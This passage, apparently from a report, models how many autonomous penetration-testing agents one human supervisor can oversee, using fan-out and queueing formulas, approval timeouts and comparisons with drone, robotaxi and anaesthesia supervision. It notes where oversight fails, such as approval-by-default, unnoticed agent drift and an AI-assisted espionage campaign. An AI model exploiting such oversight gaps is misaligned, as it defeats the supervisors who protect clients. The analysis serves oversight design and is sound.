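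Sprocket Security's *Safety Framework for Autonomous Offensive Security Agents* asks that stopping an agent preserve its partial results. This is safer as well as more convenient, because a supervisor who would lose three days of findings may wait too long to stop the agent, hoping the problem goes away. The stop switch also has to reach every agent on the engagement and every command they have started. After the stop, a person will still need the list of changes to clean up.

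Someone else must be able to stop the test if the supervisor is away. HO-009, required from Tier 2, covers how several operators share and hand over kill-switch authority. The client's operations staff are an obvious choice because they may notice a failing server before the testing firm does.

### When nobody answers

A request needs a deadline, or an agent could wait until the engagement ends. HO-003 requires a decision timeout and "default-safe behavior". Astra Security, a vendor whose team started the standard, says that HO-003 allows 15 minutes for decisions on exploitation and lateral movement, and requires an immediate stop that preserves the evidence when there is a legal trigger. Astra presumably knows the standard well, but the title of HO-003 in OWASP's list contains no number, so a firm should check the full requirement before it writes 15 minutes into a contract.

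If the supervisor misses the first deadline, the harness can escalate the request before refusing it. AWS describes workflows that notify a second reviewer or escalate to management before defaulting to a safe outcome, typically blocking the operation. With a 15-minute limit, the harness might alert the supervisor immediately, alert a deputy after five minutes, and refuse the request after 15. The deputy must have the authority to approve the action and must receive the full request.

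#### What refusal by default costs

Refusing a request delays testing. In an open-ended test, the agent can ask again later, and the test takes longer. In a fixed-length test, every hour of waiting is an hour less of the testing the client paid for.

Suppose the shop's test runs without a break from 9 a.m. on Monday to 5 p.m. on Friday, which is 104 hours, and the only supervisor works from nine to five. Nobody is available for 64 of those hours. If the agent's requests are spread evenly over the test, the harness will refuse about 61% of them the first time with a 15-minute limit. A one-hour limit lowers that only to about 58%, because the extra time helps only with requests made shortly before the supervisor arrives.

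How much a wait matters depends on what else the agent can do. If it asks at 5 p.m. to run an exploit that everything else depends on, it loses 16 hours, or 15% of the whole test. If half the night's work doesn't depend on the answer, the loss is closer to eight hours. A wait can matter more in a short test. Strobes reports that its agents finished one full test in about 3.5 hours, and a single idle wait of 15 minutes would use up 7% of that time.

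Strobes acknowledges that approval makes a test longer and recommends assigning a dedicated reviewer for the engagement. That solves most of the problem for a test lasting an afternoon. A test that runs day and night requires either paying for several shifts of reviewers or limiting the agent to pre-approved work at night. The client should know which of these it is buying, and the test report should list anything left untested because nobody answered an approval request.

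#### Why approval by default defeats the checkpoint

A firm under pressure to finish might prefer to let an action run if nobody objects in time. The exploit that might crash the shop's order server has a 1 in 50 chance of causing a $50,000 loss, so running it without asking has an expected cost of $1,000. A reviewer who catches 80% of harmful actions reduces that to $200. If the supervisor answers only 39% of requests, as with the 15-minute limit above, and the rest go ahead automatically, the expected cost is about $690. At night, when nobody answers, it is the full $1,000, and the checkpoint only delays the exploit.

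Approval by default also lets more actions run unreviewed when something is already wrong, because a supervisor dealing with an outage will miss other requests. The log might record those actions as approved, although no person made a decision. If an action is safe enough to run when nobody answers, the firm should put it on the automatic list.

Refusing a request can also be unsafe. If the agent has uploaded its text file and then needs approval to delete it, refusing leaves the file on the client's server. The supervisor should approve the clean-up together with the original action, as in the good request, so that the harness can complete the clean-up without a second approval.

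Some firms may still want the agent to wait for a set time and then go ahead unless a supervisor objects. This can be reasonable for reversible actions if someone is watching, but it is a human-on-the-loop arrangement and wouldn't satisfy a client who had asked for a person to approve each exploit.

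## How is a supervisor's capacity calculated?

A supervisor who is reading one client's request can't answer another's, so the number of engagements one person can oversee depends on how often agents request approval and how long each request takes to answer. In the early 2000s, researchers studying people who control several robots developed a simple formula based on these two factors. It gives an upper limit, assuming requests never arrive together. A queueing model instead assumes that requests arrive at random, and estimates how many will miss a deadline, such as a 15-minute limit after which a harness might refuse them.

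### Fan-out

The formula uses neglect time and interaction time. Neglect time is how long an agent works usefully before it next needs the supervisor. *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues, 2005) defines it for robots as the expected time before a neglected robot's performance drops below a chosen threshold. A robot's performance may decline gradually, but a testing agent's drops to zero as soon as it halts at a checkpoint. Interaction time is how long the supervisor needs to understand and settle one request, including the time spent remembering which client it concerns and what the agent has been doing.

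Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, start with the share of a person's time that one robot takes up:

attention demand = interaction time / (interaction time + neglect time)

A person who spends a quarter of their time on each robot can serve four. The number of robots one person can serve in theory, called fan-out, is therefore the inverse of attention demand:

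fan-out = (interaction time + neglect time) / interaction time = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Crandall and colleagues explain that the number of other robots a person can deal with while one runs unattended is neglect time divided by interaction time. The "plus one" adds the robot that is running unattended.

Suppose each engagement runs for 20 minutes between requests and each request takes the supervisor 6 minutes. These numbers are invented for illustration. One engagement then takes 6 of every 26 minutes, or 23% of the supervisor's time, and fan-out is 20/6 + 1, or about 4.3. With four engagements, the supervisor spends 24 of every 26 minutes on requests. A fifth engagement would raise that to 30 minutes of work in every 26.

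Four engagements fit only if each agent's request arrives just as the supervisor finishes with the previous one. The formula also assumes that the engagements are alike and independent. For robots that differ, Crandall and colleagues give a stricter test, which requires each robot's neglect time to be long enough for the person to deal with all the others.

The stricter test can rule out a workload that the average allows. Suppose a supervisor has two engagements like those above and a third, on a fragile network, where the agent runs for 10 minutes between requests and each request takes the supervisor 8 minutes. The third agent will sometimes have to wait, because requests from the other two can occupy the supervisor for 12 minutes. The average times still give a fan-out of 3.5, which is enough for all three engagements.

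### Testing the formula on simulated robots

Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, use a slightly different formula: fan-out equals activity time divided by interaction time. Activity time is how long a robot keeps making progress after a command, whether or not the person is watching it. In the example, this gives 20/6, or about 3.3, for an agent that stops completely during review. The two results are compatible because about 3.3 engagements are running at any moment and one more is under review, for a total of 4.3.

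The researchers tested their formula in a simulated maze, where eight people competed to find 10 hidden targets with up to 18 robots each. The three types of robot had identical controls but differed in how well they could get around obstacles. If the formula is right, a more capable robot should have a longer activity time and a higher fan-out, but the interaction time calculated from the two should stay the same. Average fan-out rose from 1.46 for the simplest type to 5.11 for the most capable, while the calculated interaction times did not differ significantly. This supports the formula only indirectly, because they calculated interaction time from the formula instead of measuring it.

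The researchers first tried to measure neglect time in advance by placing a robot at random in the maze and timing how long it ran unattended. The results were consistently too long, because people intervened before the robot stopped. They could see it heading for a dead end, or they didn't trust it and gave it shorter tasks. A testing firm that measures how long its agent runs in a laboratory could overestimate neglect time in the same way. It would do better to measure the time between a supervisor's interventions on real engagements.

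Interaction time also seems to grow with the number of robots. When Olsen and Wood ran one type of robot at different speeds, the calculated interaction time was about 40% higher at a fan-out of 4.4 than at 1.6. They attribute this to the extra effort of monitoring more robots and switching between them. A firm that times reviews with one engagement open and assumes the same time for four will probably overestimate its capacity. If interaction time grew from 6 minutes to 8, fan-out would fall from 4.3 to 3.5.

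### Waiting and lost awareness

Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, argue that the basic formula is too optimistic because it ignores waiting. An unmanned aircraft that needs help may wait because the operator is busy with another one. It may also wait because the operator hasn't noticed the problem, which they call a loss of situation awareness. They add both kinds of waiting time to the interaction time:

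fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

They measured these waits in a simulation in which 12 people each supervised four aircraft on a bombing mission. Each person used one of four versions of the software, which ranged from a plain table of times to a version that armed and fired weapons by itself unless the person objected within 30 seconds. Including the waits lowered the predicted capacity by 36% to 67%, depending on the version.

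Unnoticed problems caused 63% of the waiting when the workload was low and 72% when it was high. Common examples were forgetting to fire on a target, which left an aircraft circling needlessly, and letting an aircraft fly into a threat area. Even with the most automated version, capacity was 36% lower than the basic formula predicted. Another version recommended ways to avoid busy periods, and its users focused so much on improving the schedule that they lost track of the aircraft.

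The exact percentages are uncertain because only three people used each version, and Cummings and Mitchell warn against generalising them to other fields. If they did apply here, they would reduce a fan-out of 4.3 to between 1.4 and 2.8 engagements. A supervisor should notice an approval request more easily than a drifting aircraft because the harness can sound an alert. The finding therefore seems most relevant to problems for which an agent sends no request.

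The corrected formula is also hard to apply, because the time requests spend in the queue depends on the number of engagements, which is what the formula is supposed to determine. A firm can measure the wait with four engagements open, as Cummings and Mitchell did with four aircraft, but the wait would be different with three. Cummings and Mitchell present the result as an upper limit, not an exact prediction.

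### Where the 70% limit comes from

A common rule is to keep a supervisor's utilisation, the share of time they are busy, at or below about 70%. If requests never overlap, utilisation equals the number of engagements divided by fan-out. With a fan-out of 4.3, a 70% limit therefore allows 0.7 × 4.3, or about three engagements.

Cummings and Mitchell state that people perform significantly worse beyond 70% utilisation, citing a 1978 study of air traffic control by Schmidt, a 1983 textbook by Rouse, and an experiment by Cummings and Guerlain published in 2007. Lee, Kolling and Lewis report in *Workload Modeling using Time Windows and Utilization in an Air Traffic Control Task* that Schmidt used a queueing model and found that the average delay rose rapidly between 65% and 75% utilisation. They also report that people redirecting cruise missiles in Cummings and Guerlain's experiment performed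 significantly worse above 70%. They mention a 2010 study of unmanned vehicles in which the same effect appeared, and regard the finding as robust.

Schmidt's result concerns how long tasks wait, which can rise steeply even if the person works just as well as before. In a simple queue where requests keep arriving at the same rate however many are already waiting, the average wait before a review begins is

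interaction time × utilisation / (1 − utilisation)

With 6-minute reviews, requests wait about 11 minutes at 65% utilisation, 18 minutes at 75% and 54 minutes at 90%. The wait grows faster as utilisation rises, but there is no sudden change at 70%. The utilisation limit should depend on how long the requests can wait.

The missile experiment is better evidence that people themselves perform worse when they are too busy. But Lee and colleagues found no threshold in their own experiment, which asked 28 students to prevent collisions in a simplified air traffic control task. The chance of an error rose in a straight line, from about 30% at 50% utilisation to about 36% at 90%.

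The experiment is only loosely comparable with the 70% rule. It measured utilisation from the start of the most recent break, so the figure was low just after a break and climbed to 90% over the next few minutes. Everyone was busy about 90% of the time overall, so the experiment can't show whether someone who is 50% busy all day makes fewer mistakes than someone who is 90% busy.

None of these studies involved approving an agent's actions in a penetration test. The 70% rule is a reasonable starting point because it leaves the supervisor some slack, and simulations by Whetten, Goodrich and Guo suggest that operators may be more effective below their maximum capacity. But there is little reason to treat 70% as a sharp line between safe and dangerous workloads, and a supervisor who is busy only 60% of the time may still answer too late.

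### Requests that arrive at random

Estimating how many requests will be late requires a model of the queue. Mobility Engineering Tech's *Queuing Model for Supervisory Control of Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles* describes such a model for the supervision of unmanned vehicles.

This model has one supervisor and N engagements, and uses the same invented averages of 20 and 6 minutes. Both times vary at random and follow an exponential distribution, in which short times are common and very long ones are rare. An agent stops when it asks for approval and resumes when it gets an answer. The supervisor answers requests in the order they arrive and does no other work.

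With three engagements, the calculation begins by comparing how often different numbers of requests are open. Give the state with no open requests a weight of 1. For each additional open request, multiply the weight by the number of engagements that were still running and by 6/20, or 0.3:

- No open requests: 1
- One open request: 1 × 3 × 0.3 = 0.9
- Two open requests: 0.9 × 2 × 0.3 = 0.54
- Three open requests: 0.54 × 1 × 0.3 = 0.162

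These weights add up to 2.602. The supervisor is free only when no request is open, which happens 1/2.602, or 38%, of the time. Utilisation is therefore 62%, lower than the 69% for a perfectly timed schedule, because an agent waiting in the queue can't make new requests.

The next step is to find how many requests are ahead of a new one when it arrives. In this kind of queue, the other engagements are, on average, in the same state when a request arrives as they would be if its own engagement didn't exist. The weights for two engagements are 1, 0.6 and 0.18, so a new request has nothing ahead of it 56% of the time, one request 34% of the time and two requests 10% of the time.

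If there are k requests ahead, the supervisor has to finish k + 1 reviews within 15 minutes, which is 2.5 times the average review. The chance of failing to do so is

e^(−2.5) × (1 + 2.5 + 2.5²/2! + … + 2.5^k/k!)

This gives 8.2% with no requests ahead, 28.7% with one and 54.4% with two. Weighting these by how often each case occurs gives 0.562 × 8.2% + 0.337 × 28.7% + 0.101 × 54.4%, or about 20%.

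The table gives the results for one to five engagements. Its last column uses the same random running times but assumes that every review takes exactly 6 minutes.

| Engagements | Utilisation | Average time to settle a request | Not settled within 15 minutes | Not settled within 15 minutes if every review takes exactly 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 6.0 minutes | 8% | 0% |
| 2 | 44% | 7.4 minutes | 13% | 0% |
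| 3 | 62% | 9.2 minutes | 20% | 3% |
| 4 | 76% | 11.7 minutes | 29% | 13% |
| 5 | 86% | 14.9 minutes | 41% | 34% |

The 70% rule would allow three engagements, but one request in five would be late. If a client requires the supervisor to settle 90% of requests within 15 minutes, the limit is one engagement, even though the supervisor would be busy only 23% of the time.

That result depends heavily on how much review times vary. If every review took exactly 6 minutes, the supervisor could take three engagements and still meet the 90% target. Real reviews probably vary more, because a request to upload a test file may take a minute while a risky exploit may require a call to the client. A firm should therefore record how long each review takes, since an average of 6 minutes fits either column.

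The model also gives the queueing time for Cummings and Mitchell's formula. With three engagements, a request waits 3.2 minutes on average before its review begins, so the corrected fan-out is 20/(6 + 3.2) + 1, or about 3.2, and one supervisor can still oversee all three. With four, the average wait rises to 5.7 minutes and the corrected fan-out falls to 2.7, which is too low for four engagements. Any delay in noticing requests would lower the fan-out further.

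Each added engagement also contributes less testing, because agents spend more time halted. On average, 2.1 engagements are running when the supervisor has three, 2.5 when there are four, and 2.9 when there are five. The fifth engagement adds only about a third of one engagement's running time and slows the other four.

#### If agents keep working while they wait

Halting the agents while they wait protects the supervisor from overload. If each agent instead continued with other permitted work, and still produced a new request every 20 minutes on average, three engagements would generate nine requests an hour, and the supervisor can settle ten. Utilisation would rise to 90%, the average time to settle a request would be an hour, and about 78% of requests would miss the 15-minute deadline. With four engagements, the queue would keep growing because requests would arrive faster than the supervisor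 could answer them.

This is an extreme case, since an agent with a blocked exploit would probably make fewer requests. It still matters to a firm that lets agents continue with safe work to avoid wasting the client's time. The firm could limit each engagement to one open request, which would bring the workload closer to the figures in the table.

The model also keeps late requests in the queue until the supervisor decides on them. A harness that refuses them after 15 minutes would shorten the queue, so with several engagements the share of late requests would be somewhat lower than in the table. Much of that improvement would disappear if the agents immediately repeated the refused requests.

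### When five engagements ask at once

If five engagements send approval requests at the same moment and each review takes 6 minutes, the supervisor would finish the reviews after 6, 12, 18, 24 and 30 minutes. With a 15-minute deadline, only the first two would be finished in time. The harness would refuse the third request halfway through its review, and the supervisor would never get to the fourth or fifth.

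Under the queueing model, it is almost impossible for five engagements to all need approval at once. An engagement that runs for an average of 20 minutes between approval requests has about a 5% chance of needing approval in any given minute. If five run independently, the chance that all five do in the same minute is about 1 in 3.6 million, or roughly once in seven years of continuous testing.

In practice, engagements at one firm are unlikely to be independent because they often use the same model and harness. If the AI provider has an outage, all five agents stop together. When the service returns, their logins may have expired, and several agents may need the supervisor before they can continue.

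A model update can have the same effect if it ends the approvals for whole classes of actions on every engagement at once. The agents would then have to request approval for actions that ran automatically the day before, so a firm should schedule updates for when extra reviewers are available.

An update can also increase the workload for much longer than the first half-hour. If the new model is more cautious and sends approval requests every 10 minutes instead of every 20, three engagements would keep the supervisor busy 84% of the time instead of 62%, and the share of late requests would rise from 20% to 28%. The change affects every client at once, so moving an engagement to a colleague helps only if the colleague's agents use a different model.

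Ordinary schedules can cause surges too. Engagements that all start on Monday morning may reach their first exploits at about the same time, and agents that ran overnight may have requests ready when the supervisor arrives. A newly published vulnerability could also lead every agent to propose the same test on the same day.

Average fan-out doesn't show these peaks. *Dynamic Operator Overload* (Breslow, Gartenberg and colleagues, 2014) adapts fan-out into a model that predicts workload during the task. A testing firm could more easily calculate how long the last request would wait if every agent asked at once. With 6-minute reviews and a 15-minute deadline, the supervisor can handle simultaneous requests from two engagements but not from three. Planning every shift around the worst case would be expensive, so a firm might instead arrange for a second reviewer to step in when needed.

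### What the formulas leave out

#### Fatigue

Both fan-out and the queueing model assume that the supervisor works as well in the eighth hour as in the first. Lee and colleagues found no sign that the effects of a heavy workload accumulated from one work period to the next, but each of their trials lasted less than 20 minutes, so the finding is weak evidence about a whole shift. A tired supervisor might take longer over each request, which would lengthen the queue. They might also read less carefully, which would shorten the reviews and make their capacity appear to increase under the formulas.

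#### Switching between clients

A supervisor who switches clients must recall a different network, scope and set of rules. Olsen and Goodrich think recovering this context is probably the largest contributor to the upper limit on fan-out, however capable the robots are. Interaction time includes this recovery in principle, but a firm will miss it if it times a supervisor who has only one client and starts the clock when they open a request. Cummings and Mitchell couldn't separate it from the rest of the interaction because they couldn't tell from mouse clicks when a person had understood the new problem. Scholtz did estimate the time to regain awareness, along with the time to intervene, in *The Effect of Situation Awareness Acquisition in Determining the Ratio of Operators*.

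With three engagements, if switching adds 2 minutes to each 6-minute review, the supervisor's utilisation rises from 62% to 72% and the share of late requests rises from 20% to 35%.

#### Unequal risk

The queueing model counts all requests equally, but some delays do more harm than others. If the harness refuses a harmless test upload because nobody answered, the client loses little. A late answer about reversing a change that is slowing the payment system could be expensive. Two firms could therefore each have 20% of their requests late and expose their clients to very different losses. A firm should count late requests separately for each level of risk and check that the supervisor can always reach the most urgent ones in time.

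#### Watching and other work

The basic formula assumes that the supervisor is free whenever no agent is asking for help. A supervisor who also has to watch the agents, read their logs or talk to clients has less time for requests. Suppose they spend 2 minutes reading each engagement's log in every 26-minute cycle. With three engagements and perfect timing, requests and logs would take 92% of their time, compared with 69% for requests alone.

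*Overloaded, underloaded or in control*, a study of how many automated vehicles one person can supervise, says that most earlier studies mixed monitoring with direct interaction, which led to inconsistent findings. A firm should record monitoring and interaction separately, because monitoring takes time even when the agents make no requests.

#### Problems that raise no request

Neglect time should include only the time an agent spends working usefully without supervision. But a harness that only records when approval requests arrive also counts time when the agent may be attacking the wrong company, stuck in a loop or slowly overloading a server. With neglect time measured this way, the formula gives an agent that never asks for approval an unlimited fan-out, and a firm could double its apparent capacity by removing checkpoints.

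Neglect time can also go out of date. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems in Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent with persistent memory may change its behaviour even when nobody has updated its software. An agent that could safely run unattended for 20 minutes last month may need attention sooner now. A supervisor could detect this from the intervals between its requests only if the agent recognised that it needed help.

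## How many systems has one person supervised in practice?

Nobody appears to have published a controlled measurement of how many penetration tests one person can supervise. Such an experiment would give the same supervisors one, two, three or more engagements at a time, then count their late answers and the harmful actions they approved. Until a firm measures its own neglect and interaction times, the values it puts into the fan-out formula are guesses. Better measurements exist for other jobs where one person oversees several systems, but each job differs from penetration testing in ways that affect how many systems one person can supervise.

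### Penetration testing

The few published arrangements mostly assign one person to one test. In the ARTEMIS trial, a researcher watched each agent's session, and the vendor Strobes recommends a dedicated reviewer for each engagement. Both are cautious choices, and neither came from testing how many engagements one person could supervise well.

Bug-bounty platforms, through which companies pay outsiders to report weaknesses, provide larger numbers but no figure per supervisor. In June 2025, XBOW said its agents had submitted nearly 1,060 reports through one such platform, HackerOne, and that its security team had reviewed them before submission. This is the vendor's own claim, and without the number of reviewers and their hours, it doesn't show how much work one person can oversee. The reviews also took place after the agents had acted, and checking a finding takes a different amount of time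 from approving an exploit in advance.

The two industry standards don't fill the gap. OWASP's list of APTS requirements includes titles on operator qualifications and training (HO-018), alert fatigue (HO-016), shift handover (HO-019) and assessing several targets (AL-017). No title under Human Oversight or Graduated Autonomy gives a maximum number of engagements per operator, though the full requirements might. The requirements on alert fatigue and shift handover, which seem most relevant to an overloaded supervisor, are only recommendations.

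The Cloud Security Alliance's standard, APAS, leaves many detailed thresholds to unpublished companion documents, but it prohibits treating lower human participation as a sign of a better test. A vendor's claim that one supervisor oversees 20 engagements is therefore not evidence of the quality of those tests.

Any claimed ratio also needs a clear unit. "One person supervises 50 agents" could mean one agent for each of 50 clients, or 50 agents testing one client's network together. The second is probably much easier, because the supervisor has to remember only one scope and one set of rules. Even within one engagement, agents can need different amounts of attention. *Who Watches the Robot Hacker?* notes that a team might include L1 and L3 agents at the same time, each with a different awareness of the scope.

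A staffing ratio also counts the systems assigned to a person, even if that person doesn't understand what all of them are doing. Writing about military command, Richard and colleagues warn that an operator's presence doesn't prove that oversight exists. Agents that adapt and delegate work make it harder for the operator to keep an accurate picture of the system, and leave less time to intervene.

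### A largely automated espionage campaign

The most quoted figure from real attacks is Anthropic's estimate that people were needed at "perhaps 4-6 critical decision points per hacking campaign". The estimate comes from the company's November 2025 description of a spying campaign in which attackers used Claude for 80–90% of the work. The Decoder's *Anthropic uncovers first large-scale AI-orchestrated cyberattack* reports that the campaign targeted around 30 organisations.

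The ratio depends on what "campaign" means. If it means the whole operation, the attackers made about one critical decision for every five to eight targets. If it means the attack on one organisation, they made four to six such decisions per target, or up to 180 in total, though probably fewer because most of the attacks failed and some may have ended early. Neither reading gives the number of people involved or the hours they worked.

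On either reading, the ratio can't be applied to authorised tests. The attackers didn't have to protect their targets, so they could skip the decisions that a testing firm needs a supervisor to make.

### Developers who supervise software agents

Software developers have more everyday experience of supervising agents than almost anyone else. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 of them, including 12 who used agents daily, in July and August 2025. The interviews lasted about an hour and covered what the developers did before, during and after an agent's run.

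#### What they monitored

Much of the supervision took place before the agent started. Developers wrote standing instructions, listed things the agent must never delete, and agreed on a plan with it. They also divided the work into small pieces they could test separately. Preparation varied, and some developers accepted the default settings.

They rarely watched an agent while it worked. Most never made a point of reading its reasoning, and those who looked at the logs usually only glanced at them. Some noticed trouble from indirect signs, such as an unusually long run. One developer said that after 30 minutes to an hour, the agent began doing things they had not asked for.

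Intervening during a run often didn't work well. One developer found that correcting an agent didn't get it back on track, so the developer had to stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again. This is worrying for penetration testing, where APTS relies on supervisors being able to redirect an agent. Restarting also takes more than throwing away a bad draft of code, because the tester still has to clean up the client's systems.

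The developers discussed review after the run more than any other kind of oversight. How thoroughly they reviewed depended on what was at stake. One developer, whose code had to fit into a larger system, read and approved every line, while another was happy to let an agent "run wild" on a demonstration. Corrections added work because an agent fixing one problem might change other parts of the code, and the developer then had to review everything again. For the same reason, a testing firm could underestimate interaction time if it times only the first reading of a request.

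#### What they skipped

To save time, the developers replaced full review with four shortcuts:

- They treated the agent's plan as an accurate account of what it had done.
- They accepted code that passed its tests without reading all of it.
- They skimmed the output, the agent's explanations or its summary of changes.
- They trusted the agent when it used a technology they didn't know.

One developer gave the same prompt to two agents and felt more confident if they agreed. That could help when one agent makes a random mistake, but it would help much less in a penetration test if the target sent both agents the same false response, as in the ATOBench experiments.

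Relying on tests is the most reasonable of the four shortcuts, but also the hardest to transfer to penetration testing. A developer can run software tests as often as necessary before releasing code, but a penetration tester can check beforehand whether an exploit will crash a client's old server only by trying it on a copy, if the client has one.

Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations to systems that produce too much for anyone to check completely. That may be true of the developers' work, but it doesn't by itself justify a testing firm accepting the same shortcuts for risky exploits. The interviews also didn't measure how many errors the shortcuts let through.

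The study has other limits. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, and most had generous resources. The developers also gave their agents fairly small tasks, which made watching less necessary, whereas a penetration test can run for 15 hours. The study examined how developers supervise agents and did not try to find the largest number that one developer can supervise well.

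#### How many agents at once

Some developers now run many agents at once. In January 2026, Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's Claude Code, said he ran five sessions in his terminal and another five to ten in a browser. He is an expert describing his own use of his employer's product, and his account doesn't include a measurement of how quality changed between one session and fifteen.

A survey of 1,488 US workers by the consultancy BCG gives weak evidence of a lower limit. *When Using AI Leads to "Brain Fry"*, published in Harvard Business Review in March 2026, reports that workers' self-reported productivity rose when they used a second AI tool at the same time, rose less with a third, and fell beyond that. But the survey covered AI tools of all kinds, so three tools can't be equated with three coding agents, let alone three clients. Workers may also misjudge their own productivity.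 A better test would randomly assign developers different numbers of agents and compare the faults in the finished software.

### Operators of missiles and drones

Cummings and Guerlain asked 42 US Navy personnel to supervise 8, 12 or 16 simulated missiles in flight. The missiles flew themselves, but operators had to redirect them when urgent new targets appeared, while also handling secondary tasks.

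With 16 missiles, the operators did significantly worse on three measures of performance and were less aware of the situation. Cummings and Guerlain note a similar decline in studies of air traffic controllers, who did worse with 17 aircraft than with 10 or 11. The missile experiment has a much stronger design than a survey because the researchers set the workload and measured the results. Its weakness for this report is that it simulated one specialised job.

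The number of systems one person can supervise can vary widely, even between closely related jobs. In Cummings and Mitchell's experiment, supervising just four simulated aircraft led to long waits, mostly because operators failed to notice that an aircraft needed them. The missile operators could manage more, partly because each missile needed less from them.

One person can supervise many more systems by giving orders to groups. *Can a Single Human Supervise a Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) examines a military field exercise in which one commander directed a swarm of more than 100 drones and ground vehicles. The commander's estimated workload exceeded the overload threshold only about 3% of the time. But all the vehicles worked on the same mission, so the exercise is closer to one engagement with 100 agents than to 100 engagements.

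### Remote assistants for driverless cars

Driverless taxis have the highest ratios of systems per supervisor in daily use. When a car's software has low confidence in what to do next, it can send a question to a remote assistant, who answers it or suggests a route. The car continues to drive itself.

In February 2026, Waymo told US Senator Edward Markey that about 70 assistants were on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of about 3,000 cars, or roughly 43 cars per assistant. These are the company's own figures, and each assistant would have fewer cars on the road whenever part of the fleet was parked or charging. If all 3,000 were driving, the assistants could keep up only if each car took less than 2.3% of one assistant's time.

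Cruise, a competitor that has since closed its taxi service, reported in November 2023 that it had one assistant for every 15 to 20 cars. Its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, said cars received assistance 2–4% of the time. At that rate, the fan-out formula would allow 25 to 50 cars per assistant. With 15 to 20 cars, an assistant would be busy between 30% and 80% of the time. Cruise therefore seems to have given each assistant well under the theoretical maximum number of cars.

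On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco switched off many traffic lights. Waymo's cars could treat a dead light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes sent an assistant a confirmation request. Waymo said its cars crossed more than 7,000 dead junctions that day, but that a surge of requests produced a backlog. Some cars waited so long that they added to the traffic jams. A ratio of cars to assistants that works on an ordinary day can fail when one cause affects the whole fleet. An outage at an AI provider could similarly affect every engagement at a testing firm.

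Some harm also happens too quickly for any assistant to prevent, so the car itself has to prevent it. In October 2023, another car knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car, which hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. An assistant could hardly have understood the situation in time.

### Anaesthetists with several operating rooms

Anaesthesia has something the other cases lack, which is evidence from hundreds of thousands of real patients. Medicare, the US public insurance programme mainly for older people, pays a doctor for "medical direction" of up to four anaesthetics at once. The limit is a payment rule. It comes with conditions, and the doctor must:

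- examine each patient beforehand and prescribe the anaesthetic plan;
- take part personally in the most demanding stages, including the start and end of the anaesthetic where applicable;
- check on each patient at frequent intervals and remain available for emergencies.

Each patient also has another qualified person in the room, such as a nurse anaesthetist, so one doctor overseeing four cases works in a team of five.

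Burns, Saager and colleagues (2022), in *Association of Anesthesiologist Staffing Ratio With Surgical Patient Morbidity and Mortality*, compared surgical patients' outcomes at different staffing ratios, using records of 578,815 adults who had major surgery at 23 US hospitals between 2010 and 2017. They matched otherwise similar patients. The outcome was death within 30 days or one of several serious complications.

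| Average number of cases per anaesthetist | Patients who died or had a serious complication |
|---|---|
| More than 1, up to 2 | 5.06% |
| More than 2, up to 3 | 5.25% |
| More than 3, up to 4 | 5.75% |

The first and last groups differ by about one harmed patient in every 145. The researchers didn't assign the ratios at random, so hospitals with higher ratios may have differed in other ways. Still, the results are a good reason not to assume that supervision at a permitted maximum is as good as it would be with fewer cases. A small testing firm would not notice an increase of this size in its own records.

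Averages also don't show how often two patients need the doctor at the same time. Epstein and Dexter (2012), in *Influence of Supervision Ratios by Anesthesiologists on First-case Starts and Critical Portions of Anesthetics*, used one hospital's records to calculate how often that would happen. With two rooms per anaesthetist, critical stages would overlap on 35% of days, and with three rooms on 99%. Most of the overlaps came from the first operations of the morning, which started at about the same time. Engagements that all begin on Monday morning could create the same problem.

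### How a penetration test compares

The table compares the cases. The ratios come from the sources above, but the entries on harm and similarity are rough judgements.

| Work | Systems per person | How often the person is needed | Time to harm | Can the harm be undone? | Similarity between tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authorised penetration test | One in the ARTEMIS trial; no measured limit | Depends on the checkpoints | Seconds for a crash, days for a false report | Often, but not if data leaks | Low between clients |
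| Espionage campaign | About 30 targets; number of people unknown | 4–6 critical decisions per campaign | Of little concern to the attackers | Of little concern to the attackers | Unknown |
| Software agents | 10–15 sessions in Cherny's own account | Mostly before and after each task | Usually after release | Usually, before release | High within one project |
| Simulated missiles | 8 or 12, with a decline at 16 | When urgent targets appear | Minutes | No | High |
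| Driverless taxis | About 43 at Waymo; 15–20 at Cruise | 2–4% of the time at Cruise | Seconds | Not if someone is hurt | High |
| Anaesthesia | Up to 4, each with another clinician | At the start and end, and in emergencies | Minutes | Often not | Moderate |

A penetration testing agent can stop before a dangerous action and do no harm while it waits for approval, unless it has left a change half finished. If the approval is late, the client usually just loses testing time. Delays are riskier with the missiles, the taxis and the operating room, because a missile keeps flying, a stopped taxi may block a junction, and a patient may die if the anaesthetist is late. Penetration testing has this advantage only for actions that have a checkpoint. For any other action, the supervisor has to notice trouble in time, as a drone operator does.

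A remote assistant for taxis can often answer from a camera image in seconds, because the cars are alike and the traffic rules are familiar. A penetration testing supervisor may need several minutes to understand an exploit on an unfamiliar network, and longer reviews reduce the number of engagements one person can oversee. If each review took 6 minutes, as in the earlier invented example, one person could oversee 43 engagements only if each agent ran for about 4.2 hours between requests and the requests never overlapped.

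Tests for different clients are also less alike than missiles on the same map. One client may forbid an action that is routine for another. A firm testing 20 similar web shops under the same rules would have an easier job than one testing a hospital, a bank and a factory.

Supervisors have less opportunity to correct mistakes in penetration testing than in software development. Most of a coding agent's errors stay in a draft until someone releases it, while a testing agent may be working on live systems from its first exploit. But a well-written approval request covers one action on one target, which can be much easier to judge than thousands of lines of new code.

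Anaesthesia seems the closest match in the judgement it requires. An expert makes a few high-stakes decisions, many of them at predictable stages, and leaves routine work to trained people who watch the patient continuously and can call for help. An AI agent may not recognise that it needs help. Because the four-case limit applies with a clinician in every room, it is poor evidence that one person can supervise four engagements with nobody else watching.

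Finally, a client's defenders may plant decoys. Traffic lights and patients can be hard to read, but they don't involve decoys, so none of these ratios includes the time a supervisor would need to check for deception.

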